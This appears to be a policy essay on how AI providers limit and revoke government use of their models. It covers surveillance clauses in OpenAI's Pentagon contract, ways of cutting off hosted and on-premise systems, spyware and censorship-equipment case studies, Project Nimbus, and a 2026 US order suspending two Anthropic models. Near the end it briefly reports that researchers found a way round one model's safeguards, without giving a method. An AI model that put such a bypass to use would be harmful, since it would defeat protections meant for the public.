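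The department had already asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document described in Biddle (2026), *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The Intercept, a news site, obtained the document through a freedom of information lawsuit. OpenAI says that the wording came from a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept had requested only final documents in the lawsuit, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Under either account, a large customer asked for weaker restrictions, and other governments could do the same.

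The papers released in that lawsuit also include an amendment dated 27 February with a section headed "System Oversight", which might explain how OpenAI's verification works. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reported in September that the government had redacted the whole section. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this proves little because the government had not yet released the equivalent papers on those companies' classified work. The amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to help military staff use the system, including at combatant commands. These engineers might well notice misuse, but the published terms don't give them the power to stop it.

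### The wording on surveillance

The first version of the contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons (roughly, American citizens and permanent residents), "as consistent with" a list of surveillance laws. Critics immediately saw a gap. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and that letting AI analyse enough of it could amount to mass surveillance.

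The March additions bar the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. The department understands this to rule out "deliberate" tracking with purchased personal data. As of 3 March, the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI has since told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects the red lines.

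The additions did not satisfy independent critics, who object mostly to single words. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, focuses on "intentionally" and "deliberate". US agencies have long described the American data they collect in foreign intelligence work as incidental. He cites US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one per cent of them were American, the military would have acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

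His point about the word "surveillance" matters more for the interior ministry. The US government has long held that surveillance means collecting communications, not searching those it has already collected. A model that sorts recorded calls collects nothing, so on that reading a contract could ban surveillance and still permit everything the ministry does with its transcripts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to relying on applicable law because the government has interpreted that law loosely enough to allow mass surveillance. It also argues that technical assurances are no substitute for enforceable legal limits.

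OpenAI responds to part of this by saying that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes cannot loosen it. For autonomous weapons, the published excerpt does cite a directive by its date, 25 January 2023. But it cites the surveillance laws only by name or year of enactment, next to "applicable" directives, and a department lawyer could argue that this wording means whatever applies at the time. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Laperruque asks whether another military unit could run tasks on their behalf. An account-level block would not prevent that, since the requests would come from an approved user.

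Some people at OpenAI shared the unease. Noam Brown, a researcher there quoted by TechRadar, said the new language dealt with the questions the original left open, but that people's safety should not depend on the good faith of AI companies or spy agencies.

### What another country's population would get

If the same clauses were copied word for word into the interior ministry's contract, they would protect almost nobody in the country. The members of the strike committee are not US persons, and the Fourth Amendment and the other American laws on the list do not bind a foreign ministry.

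A sensible drafter would substitute the recipient's own nationals and laws. The protection would then be as good as those laws. If police need a judge's order and a serious offence to tap a phone, the clause would add protection, because an illegal tap would also breach the contract and the provider could act on it even if the local prosecutor would not. If the law lets the minister tap phones to protect public order, "all lawful purposes" would allow the government to tap a strike committee's phones from the start. A government that wants to monitor its opponents can often change the law too, and the provider's limit would change with it unless the contract tied the limit to the earlier version.

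OpenAI later adopted a broader rule in its principles for national security partnerships, which were in force by October 2026. The principles rule out support for mass domestic surveillance, defined as surveillance by a government of "its own population or other people within its jurisdiction". OpenAI has confirmed that they also cover its existing work with the Department of War. They would therefore protect the ministry's population from bulk monitoring, whereas the contract's wording on US persons would not.

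The prohibition leaves gaps in protection at home and abroad. It covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so a government could argue that a statute authorises its programme and a retention limit constrains it. A separate rule against retaliating for "the lawful exercise of rights" would help strikers only where striking is legal. The definition also does not cover mass surveillance of foreigners outside a government's jurisdiction. Whether it covers Unit 8200's recordings of Palestinians in the occupied territories therefore depends on what "jurisdiction" means. Israel and the International Court of Justice have disagreed about whether Israel's human rights obligations extend to Palestinians there, and OpenAI's document does not define the term.

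The choice of customer may matter more than any of this wording. OpenAI's principles give priority to the United States and its allies, but alliance alone does not qualify a government. The company also weighs democratic governance, respect for human rights and the quality of oversight, and may narrow, suspend or end a partnership that goes wrong. It expects its decisions to build up like case law and plans to share those precedents within the company, so a union in the recipient country could not easily find out why OpenAI had approved that country's interior ministry.

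### How other providers' policies compare

Anthropic's published *Usage Policy* is much stricter about the kind of work the ministry wants. It bans tracking people without their consent by monitoring their communications, movements or associations. The ban includes "analysis of previously collected data", which Laperruque found to be a gap in OpenAI's contract. It also covers monitoring in police investigations and building or improving surveillance tools. Read literally, it would stop the ministry from sorting even a kidnapper's calls. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

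A government can negotiate exceptions to a provider's public usage policy. Anthropic may sign contracts that tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In 2024 it described exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking or identifying covert influence campaigns. Outsiders generally can't read these contracts.

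OpenAI has a similar arrangement but starts from a different default. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, require the company's review and approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose. They also bar real-time remote biometric identification in public places, facial recognition databases built without consent, and profiling of people by their social behaviour. OpenAI can grant exceptions to some restrictions, each limited to an approved partner, use and set of conditions.

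Anyone who runs a platform that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models now also needs the company's approval. This could help in cases like the Israeli military's purchase of GPT-4 through Microsoft, but approving a platform doesn't tell OpenAI who each of the platform's customers is.

Microsoft's standard terms, which it invoked in the Unit 8200 case, prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Unlike OpenAI's definition, the wording covers civilians of any country. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use its AI for surveillance, as The Intercept noted in its report on the contracts. OpenAI removed its policy's ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, but the changelog entry for that month mentions only clearer wording and more specific guidance.

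A government that signs a multi-year contract may find that the provider changes its public usage policy during the term. The country's population has even less protection, since nobody needs its consent.

### The same call in a murder inquiry and a crackdown

Even a provider willing to enforce a strict rule would find it hard in practice, because sorting calls takes the same steps whatever the police want from them. For example, the ministry's model might receive a transcript in which a man asks a friend to bring the others to the station at six and to leave their phones at home. The model is told to summarize the call, list the names and places, and rate its urgency. A detective investigating a murder and an officer tracking the strike committee would both want this call at the top of the queue.

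The two requests can match word for word. A classifier that scores one request at a time would have to give both the same score, however good it was, because the text doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes them. In its principles, OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem for military work, where the same capability may count as offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context.

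The new category would reveal the purpose only if the official labelled it honestly. The label "people planning demonstrations" might trigger a block, but "planned gatherings" probably would not, and detectives following a violent gang have a good reason to use the second label.

Comparing many requests helps more. Suppose a classifier flags calls that mention political activity, but also wrongly flags one per cent of ordinary calls. It would wrongly flag 400 of the organised-crime unit's 40,000 daily calls. If a fifth of the strike committee's 600 calls mention the strike, it would flag those 120 as well. Fewer than one flag in four would then concern the strike. If the system blocked every flagged call, the unit would lose 400 ordinary calls a day, any of which might be the kidnapper's.

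If each request carried a code identifying the phone that sent it, a reviewer could see that the 30 committee phones averaged four flags a day each, while the others averaged one every five days. Within a week, the reviewer would have a short list of phones to ask about. But the ministry could remove the codes or change them daily unless the contract required stable ones.

Even that list would not show whether the surveillance was legitimate. If someone had murdered a union official, detectives might tap the same 30 phones for a good reason, and their requests would produce the same cluster of flags. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer needs to know which offence justifies each tap, who authorised it and when it expires. Later events would also help, because a murder inquiry should lead to a charge or close, whereas surveillance of a movement often continues without a charge.

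A provider could build part of this into the service without reading any calls. A court would issue a digitally signed code with each warrant, specifying the phone and the expiry date. The ministry would attach the code to every request from that phone, and the provider's system would reject requests without a valid code. The service-level block would then depend on a judge's decision about the purpose, which a text filter cannot assess. The check would work over an API, and in a sovereign cloud if the provider or a trustworthy operator ran it. After on-premise transfer, the ministry could remove the check.

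The system would still have weaknesses. An official could attach a gang member's code to a striker's call, so someone with access to both the warrants and the recordings would have to compare samples. A compliant judge could also sign whatever the minister asked for.

The provider is badly placed to do that comparison. In its principles, OpenAI says it is "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and accepts that it may have limited visibility in highly sensitive settings. It wants government oversight officials to have access to high-risk systems, with extra tools such as audit logs where the risk justifies them. In August 2026 it announced an initiative, described in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, to give oversight bodies in democracies expertise and tools. An independent inspector with those tools could catch the ministry reusing a gang member's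 warrant, though an inspector who reports to the interior minister probably would not look for this.

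## Revocation: what stops working when the provider withdraws

An inspector who catches the interior ministry using a warrant for a gang member to sort strikers' calls may conclude that no restriction will hold and ask the provider to shut the system off. The provider can do this only if it has the power to revoke access.

Companies that leave a country under criticism usually announce that they have "stopped sales" or "ended business" there, which can mean very different things for a ministry that uses their software to sort transcripts. If the provider has only refused a new sale, the ministry's existing software will keep working, possibly for years. If the provider has ended support, the software will run until something breaks that the ministry can't repair. If the provider has stopped sending new versions, the software will run as before but may become less useful as the world changes.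 Only revocation would stop the ministry from using the software to sort transcripts the next morning.

### How a provider cuts off a system

When a provider withdraws API access, it disables the account and its servers reject the next request. Programs that have already logged in may continue for an hour or so, until their temporary access tokens expire. The ministry keeps whatever it has downloaded but may lose files stored only with the provider. Providers commonly keep a closed account's files for a fixed period, often 90 days, so the customer can collect them, then delete them. If the ministry is accused of abuse, allowing it to collect the files lets it keep the archive, but deleting them may destroy evidence that a court will want.

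Withdrawing encryption keys works on systems that run outside the provider's premises but still depend on the provider. The provider delivers the model encrypted, and the recipient's machine has to fetch a key from the provider each time it starts. If the provider refuses the key, the model won't load. A machine that is already running has the readable weights in memory, so it may continue until someone restarts it, unless the software also requires a new key every day. This method can't be used on air-gapped machines because they can't fetch keys.

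On-premise machines usually rely on licences that expire. The provider issues a small file with an end date, digitally signed so that the recipient can't change it, and the software won't run after that date. If the provider learns of abuse at a random point in a twelve-month licence, it will wait six months on average for the licence to run out. The recipient can try setting the machine's clock back, so developers make this harder by having the software record the latest date the clock has shown. Model weights are harder to revoke because the recipient may be able to run them in other software that doesn't check for a licence.

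Stopping updates and spare parts is the slowest method, and its effect depends on what the system is used for. Tools that break into phones go out of date quickly because phone makers keep fixing the flaws they exploit. A model that sorts calls in a long-established language is affected much less. It will mainly miss new slang and the names of people who became prominent after its training.

Spare parts give the provider little leverage over a small system. The organised-crime unit's 24 million tokens a day come to about 280 a second, which one server with eight graphics processors could probably handle. If the ministry bought four such servers, five per cent of the remaining processors failed each year, and technicians moved the working ones between servers, the ministry would have at least eight working processors for about 27 years. Power supplies and memory would fail long before that,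 but the ministry could buy those elsewhere. A system built to process a whole population's calls would run short of processors much sooner.

| Method | Time to effect | What stops | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the account | Minutes to hours | All use, and access to files stored with the provider | Downloaded outputs, instructions, trained staff |
| Withdrawing keys | The next restart or key check | The locked model, and any data locked with the same keys | Readable copies, hardware, trained staff |
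| Letting a licence expire | Up to the rest of the term | The licensed software | Data, outputs, hardware, trained staff |
| Stopping updates and parts | Months to decades | Nothing at first; later, tasks that need new versions or more machines | The working system and everything it has produced |

Trained staff remain useful after the provider withdraws, because an analyst who has learned which instructions produce useful summaries can give almost the same instructions to another company's model.

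### Nayara's email and the prosecutor's mailbox

Two disputes over Microsoft's office software show what customers experience when a hosted service is cut off. Sanctions prompted both, not abuse of the software, and neither customer was a repressive agency.

In July 2025 the European Union added Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, to its 18th package of sanctions against Russia, mainly because the Russian company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, and staff lost email and Teams messaging. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reported that the company was moving its communications to Rediff, an Indian provider, in the meantime. In a statement carried by PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara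 said Microsoft was also restricting the company's access to its own data and tools, although Nayara held fully paid-up licences.

Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. ThePrint reported that Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, just before the hearing. The outage lasted between two days and a little over a week, depending on when it began. ThePrint dates the cut-off to 28 July, while Particle.news' *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Ahead of Delhi High Court Hearing* dates it to around 22 July. The earlier date seems more likely, because otherwise Nayara would have lost its services, filed a case and obtained a court notice on the same day.

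Nayara said afterwards that its data was intact. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that the company withdrew its petition, and the court left it free to return if the problem recurred. Microsoft said it was discussing continued service with the European Union, according to Metro Vaartha's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing*. A provider can evidently restore a hosted account as easily as it can close one. A government that lost a hosted AI service could sue or lobby in the same way and be back online within a week.

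How to interpret the International Criminal Court's case depends on who cut off the access. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, then the court's chief prosecutor. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. A later Associated Press article, *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC* (Quell, 2026), also presents the loss of email as a consequence of the sanctions.

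Microsoft doesn't dispute that Khan lost the account. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but that it had never ceased or suspended services to the court itself. Its president repeated the point to journalists in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft didn't say in either statement who disabled the account.

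In February 2026, Microsoft executive Hugh Milward was more definite before British MPs. According to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's service, and compared this to Parliament's IT department deciding whether an MP's email works. An MP objected that Khan had no reason to give up the account. Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises a report in The Register. The company returned to its earlier wording about being in contact throughout.

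Both accounts may be accurate but incomplete. A customer's administrators and the provider can each disable an individual user's account. The court's staff may have disabled Khan's because they expected Microsoft to act if they didn't, or because they feared losing the rest of the court's service. Either way, Khan lost access. The equivalent in a government AI system would be a provider pressing a ministry to remove one police unit's access, after which each could say the other had made the decision.

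The court took the episode as a warning. An official estimated that over ninety per cent of its work had depended directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025 (Asser Institute, *US sanctions against the ICC*, 2026). Court staff told Quell that the court had moved from Microsoft to a German software provider earlier in 2026, and in September ANP reported that it had stopped using Microsoft's software (*ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft*, 2026). On 9 October, Washington announced sanctions on the whole institution (Gore-Langton, *Trump administration sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026).

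The US sanctions against the International Criminal Court take effect only after six months, according to The Hague Insider's *US sanctions against ICC to take effect in six months* (2026). The US Treasury also issued a licence covering certain telecommunications and enterprise software for the court, which is listed in the notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) allowed 30 days to wind down existing dealings with people the Treasury had sanctioned that August. So although a provider can cut off access in minutes, a legal cut-off can take months to come into force, which gives the customer time to leave.

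### Phone-unlocking tools that kept working

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces a tool that unlocks phones and copies their contents. It runs on equipment in the police station, so an officer can unlock a phone without the company's servers.

In March 2021 Cellebrite announced that it would stop selling to Russia and Belarus. Eitay Mack, an Israeli human rights lawyer, had petitioned Israel's Supreme Court over the exports, with evidence that Russian investigators had used Cellebrite's tool on opposition figures. The announcement concerned sales, and the devices already in Russia stayed there. In October 2022 the newspaper Haaretz reported that Russian investigators were still using them on detainees' phones.

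The devices must have lost some of their value by then, because Cellebrite needs constant research to keep up with phone makers. Documents leaked in 2024 showed that even the version current at the time could not open most iPhones running the latest software. But people under arrest often carry older phones or haven't installed updates, so a tool last updated in 2021 would still have opened many of their phones. For the rest, investigators could turn to Russia's own makers of phone-extraction software.

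Cellebrite used stronger words about Serbia, saying on 25 February 2025 that it had found it appropriate "to stop the use of our products by the relevant customers", according to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025). It was responding to an Amnesty report of 16 December 2024, which began with the case of the reporter Slaviša Milanov. Police stopped Milanov in traffic in February 2024 and held his phone while they questioned him, The Record reported. He noticed afterwards that the phone's data and wifi settings were off and took it to Amnesty's technical team, who found traces of Cellebrite's tool and of spyware made in Serbia.

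About a year passed between the search of Milanov's phone and the cut-off. Outsiders took ten months to find and publish the evidence, and Cellebrite took 71 days to act on the report. The abuse continued during those 71 days. The SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025) reports that on 25 December police held a student activist who had tried to attend a ruling-party rally, and that Amnesty later found someone had used Cellebrite's tool on the student's phone. In a passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Serbia*, Amnesty says it found at least two further cases and that the security services seemed confident of their impunity.

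The Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation's *Cellebrite suspends services to Serbia after confirming its technology was misused* (2025) treats the suspension as the company's own confirmation of the findings, and notes that Cellebrite didn't name the users concerned. Without their names, outsiders can't check whether those users' devices stopped working. The suspension could not disable the Serbian spyware, but may have made the spyware harder to install, since officers first had to get into a locked phone.

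### Sandvine's equipment in Belarus and Egypt

Sandvine, a company founded in Canada, sells equipment that inspects internet traffic and can block or redirect it. On 9 August 2020 Belarus held a disputed presidential election, and the government cut off much of the internet as protests began. Bloomberg reported later that month that Sandvine's equipment had helped the government do this. Sandvine at first defended the sale. On 15 September it cancelled the deal, saying that the government had used its product to violate human rights and that this ended the licence agreement.

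Belarus lost software updates and technical support. Sandvine's machines were already in the country, on a state-controlled network, and the authorities went on restricting mobile internet during the weekend protests that autumn. It is uncertain how much of that blocking ran through Sandvine's machines. Without updates, a traffic filter stays useful longer than a phone-unlocking tool, because outdated software can still block a list of banned websites, although it will gradually fail to recognise new apps.

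Sandvine took far longer to withdraw from Egypt. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked the company's devices to the redirection of Egyptian internet users in March 2018, and Sandvine rejected the findings. In September 2023 the group reported that someone had used a Sandvine device on an Egyptian network to send spyware to the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, who was planning to run for president. Five months later the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on its Entity List, which restricts companies' access to American technology.

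Being placed on the US Entity List hurt Sandvine much more than criticism had. In September 2024 the company said that it had left 32 countries, would leave 24 more, and would end service in Egypt by the end of March 2025. The Commerce Department removed it from the list in October 2024. Seven years passed between Citizen Lab's first report and the end of service, and Sandvine left only because its own supplies were threatened. Ending service doesn't remove the equipment from Egypt's networks.

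### Spyware that depended on its maker

NSO Group, another Israeli company, could do much more to its customers than Cellebrite or Sandvine could. Its product, Pegasus, infects a phone and copies its messages. In November 2024, a US court unsealed filings from WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO. Testimony in them suggests that a customer typed in a phone number and pressed a button, and NSO's system did the rest, delivering the spyware through servers that NSO had arranged. NSO had long said that its government customers, not NSO, operated Pegasus. The filings also show that NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse.

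One of the few cut-offs that outsiders can reconstruct began in August 2020, when NSO warned the lawyers of Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, that someone might have used Pegasus against them. A Citizen Lab researcher reached the lawyers independently at about the same time. An English court later found that agents of the ruler were responsible, and NSO told the court that it had shut down the customer's system. NSO helped to detect this abuse, but the victims included a prominent British lawyer whose case was before a London court, and a strike committee would be less likely to receive such a warning.

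Saudi Arabia's experience shows that Pegasus soon starts to fail without maintenance from its maker, NSO. The New York Times Magazine reported in 2022 that Israel's defence ministry had let the kingdom's export licence lapse in 2020, which kept NSO from doing routine maintenance, and that the Saudi systems began to crash. After the crown prince called Israel's prime minister, officials had NSO turn the service back on. Reuters also reported in 2022 that Saudi Arabia was a customer of QuaDream, a smaller Israeli rival, so the kingdom had other options.

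The Italian spyware maker Hacking Team could reportedly suspend a customer's system remotely, even though police and intelligence agencies ran its software on their own servers. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files, including source code, customer lists and emails. Hacking Team asked its customers to stop using the software while it prepared a new version, but it had no control over anyone else who downloaded the leaked code. Five years later the security firm Kaspersky found unknown attackers using a tool built from that code.

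Hacking Team's customers don't seem to have been without its spyware for long. ESET, a Slovak security firm, reported in 2018 that it had found new versions, built between September 2015 and October 2017, on machines in fourteen countries. The leaked emails also showed that a suspension could be part of a sales negotiation. Hacking Team had suspended service to an Ethiopian agency after Citizen Lab linked the company's spyware to attacks on exiled journalists, and was discussing a new contract with the agency within months.

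A provider can end use of a system more easily when each use needs something only the provider can supply, such as a server, a key or a newly discovered flaw in a phone. Pegasus and Cellebrite's tool both sat on the customer's premises, so the location of the equipment doesn't explain why one provider could end use and the other struggled to. A language model copied onto the ministry's machines needs nothing of this kind from the provider, so in this respect it is more like Sandvine's filters than Pegasus.

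### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Who detected abuse | Time to cut-off | Did use stop? | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | EU sanctions | No abuse of the software alleged | Days after the sanctions | Yes, for two to about eight days | Rediff, then Microsoft again |
| Microsoft and the court's prosecutor, 2025 | US sanctions | No abuse of the software alleged | Three months or less | Yes, for one user; who acted is in dispute | Proton Mail; later a German provider for the court |
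| Cellebrite in Russia and Belarus, 2021 | Petition in Israel | Lawyer and activists | Months after the evidence became public | Not in Russia, by 2022 reporting | Russian tools available |
| Cellebrite in Serbia, 2025 | Amnesty report | Journalist and Amnesty | 71 days after the report | Claimed for unnamed customers | Not known; Serbian spyware remained |
| Sandvine in Belarus, 2020 | Press reports after the shutdown | Journalists | 37 days after the election | Updates ended; blocking continued | Not known |
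| Sandvine in Egypt, 2018–2025 | US Entity List | Citizen Lab | Seven years after the first report | Service ended; equipment may still run | Not known |
| Hacking Team's customers, 2015 | Theft of its code | Intruder's leak | Days | For a time | Newer versions from the same company |
| NSO and its Dubai customer, 2020 | Hacking of lawyers' phones | NSO and Citizen Lab | Months at most | Yes, according to NSO | Not known |

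These cases are not a random sample. Each became public because journalists, researchers, courts or sanctions officials exposed it, so the table leaves out cut-offs that both sides kept quiet and, probably a much larger group, abuses that no provider acted on. Cases in which the provider withdrew and the customer gave up would also attract less reporting than cases in which the tool turned up again. The sample can show that customers sometimes keep using a tool after the provider withdraws, but not how often.

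The comparison between hosted and installed systems is also weaker than the table suggests. Both hosted cases come from sanctions on companies or officials, where the provider had a government list of exactly whom to cut off. The installed cases are mostly about abuse, which somebody had to find and prove first. That may explain some of the difference in speed. In the closest hosted case of abuse, Microsoft's partial cut-off of Unit 8200, 50 days passed between the Guardian's article and Smith's announcement, which is slower than Sandvine in Belarus.

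### What the interior ministry would keep

Most of the delay in the ministry's case comes from discovering the misuse and investigating it, and little of it is technical. Suppose the official adds the category for people planning demonstrations on 1 March, a newspaper reveals it on 1 September, and the provider takes 50 days to investigate and decide, as Microsoft did. At 600 calls a day, the model has sorted 110,400 of the strike committee's calls by 1 September. It sorts another 30,000 while the provider investigates.

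With API access, the sorting then stops within hours. With a twelve-month licence on the ministry's own machines, it continues for another six months on average, and the model sorts about 109,000 more calls. After an on-premise transfer without a licence check, it continues for as long as the ministry wants. Hosted access would therefore spare the committee much future surveillance, but the model would already have sorted 140,400 calls. A provider could reduce that number by suspending the unit's account on the day of the article, before investigating, but this would interrupt the kidnapping cases based only on a news story.

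The files from those calls would survive any of these methods. If each summary is 30 words long, together they contain about 4.2 million words, or about 25 megabytes of plain text, which fits on a memory stick. They would include the names, meeting places and contacts of the committee's members, which an officer can use without any AI. The ministry may also have passed copies to prosecutors or to another police force that the provider has never dealt with.

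How quickly the ministry could replace the model would depend mainly on whether it already ran its own system. If it had only used an API, it would need to buy servers and hire people to run them, or find another provider willing to take on a customer with a bad reputation, and either could take months. A ministry that already ran the system on its own machines could load an open-weight model the same week. It could also train the new model on the old one's outputs. A year of the organised-crime unit's traffic would leave 14.6 million transcripts, each labelled with a category and an urgency level. Providers' terms commonly forbid using outputs to build a competing model, but a ministry that has already lost the service has little reason to obey them.

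## Who is allowed to switch the service off

An interior ministry could negotiate a contract that forbids the provider to suspend a hosted service. While the contract runs, the ministry's access would be nearly as secure against a cut-off as a copy on its own machines would be. The provider's home government may order a cut-off that the provider opposes, and a powerful customer may punish a provider for reserving the right to refuse certain uses.

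### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its security services and military units. The contract, known as Project Nimbus, runs for an initial seven years and can be extended. In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a finalised version of the contract. According to +972's article, which The Wire republished, the contract forbids both companies from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaches their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

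Israeli officials drafted this clause two years before the war in Gaza. They worried that employees or shareholders might press the companies to withdraw, or that activists might sue in Europe over the use of the technology in the occupied territories. In one document they described the danger that a company would "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. According to the Finance Ministry's analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Only the first limit concerns abuse, and Israel can change its own laws.

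The contract also covers foreign court orders for data, which often forbid a cloud company to tell the customer about the disclosure. In that case, the reporters found, the company must pay the Israeli government within 24 hours of handing over the data. The amount in shekels is the foreign country's telephone dialling code, padded with zeros to four digits. A disclosure to the United States (+1) would cost 1,000 shekels and one to Italy (+39) 3,900. If the court's order ruled out even this signal, the company would pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000, so Israel would know that a foreign country had its data but not which one. A ministry warned in this way could move its remaining files before investigators requested more.

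Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that the payments could violate a company's duty to keep a subpoena secret. Israeli officials seem to have seen the problem, noting that their demands "might collide" with US law.

Amazon replied that it had no processes for getting round its confidentiality obligations, and Google denied involvement in anything illegal. Neither answered whether it had ever made such a payment. On the ban on suspension, Google declined to say which demands it had accepted, but insisted that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. The Intercept had reported earlier that an "adjusted" set of policies applies, so Google's statement and the leak may both be accurate. The Finance Ministry said the suggestion that Israel compels companies to break the law was baseless. It also said that both companies are bound by "stringent contractual obligations",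 which it would not disclose.

The evidence for the ban is fairly strong, although the reporters have not published the contract. They cite both the contract and a government memo, circulated some months after the signing, that said the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to Israel's.

Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they accepted these conditions. Microsoft evidently offered less, but the reporters do not say which terms it refused, or whether it refused any outright. Microsoft's separate contracts with the Israeli military allowed it to disable some of the Defence Ministry's subscriptions in September 2025. If Israel did move its archive of Palestinian phone calls to Amazon, it left a provider that could lawfully cut off access for one that had apparently promised never to do so.

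Suppose the interior ministry had signed a seven-year contract with the same clause, and after six months a newspaper revealed the category for people planning demonstrations. At 600 calls a day, the model could sort another 1.4 million of the strike committee's calls before the contract ended. The provider could still close the account, but it would have to pay the penalties. Nobody outside the deal knows how large Israel made those penalties.

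A contract clause that forbids a provider to stop service cannot bind the provider's home government. If Washington ordered Google and Amazon to stop serving a foreign customer, they would have to either breach their contract with that customer or commit a crime under US law.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The United States gave such an order in June 2026, though not because of anything a customer had done. It covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its follow-up, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

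| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order creating a voluntary government review of advanced models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern | Anthropic receives a Commerce Department letter suspending access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own staff |
| 12 June, evening | Anthropic disables both models for every customer |
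| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The department had ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Its resellers had to cut off access too. Amazon Web Services said late that evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as LBC reported.

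The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the disputed prompt essentially asked the model to fix some code.

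Anthropic's explanation seems more convincing on the narrow technical point, because a weakness that many public models share is a poor reason to withdraw only two of them. But the government also had to judge, within days, what else a bypass might unlock in the strongest model then available.

Neither account involves a foreign government misusing the models. The stated ground was national security, and the order applied equally to a Canadian law office, a German hospital and a secret police force. The department could have written an order about repression, much as it did when it put Sandvine on the Entity List after the spyware case in Egypt. But a home government revokes access for its own reasons, which may have little to do with how a customer treats its population.

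The terms on which the government lifted the controls also reflect those reasons. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. It promised US agencies earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5* presents the lifting as a result of these commitments. None of them gives foreign customers notice or an appeal if the government withdraws the models again.

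The directive would not have helped the strike committee even if the interior ministry had been using Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so the ministry could have switched to an older one that evening, and sorting transcripts by urgency does not need the strongest model. Customers who depended on abilities specific to the new models, such as teams hunting for flaws in critical software, would have had more trouble finding a replacement.

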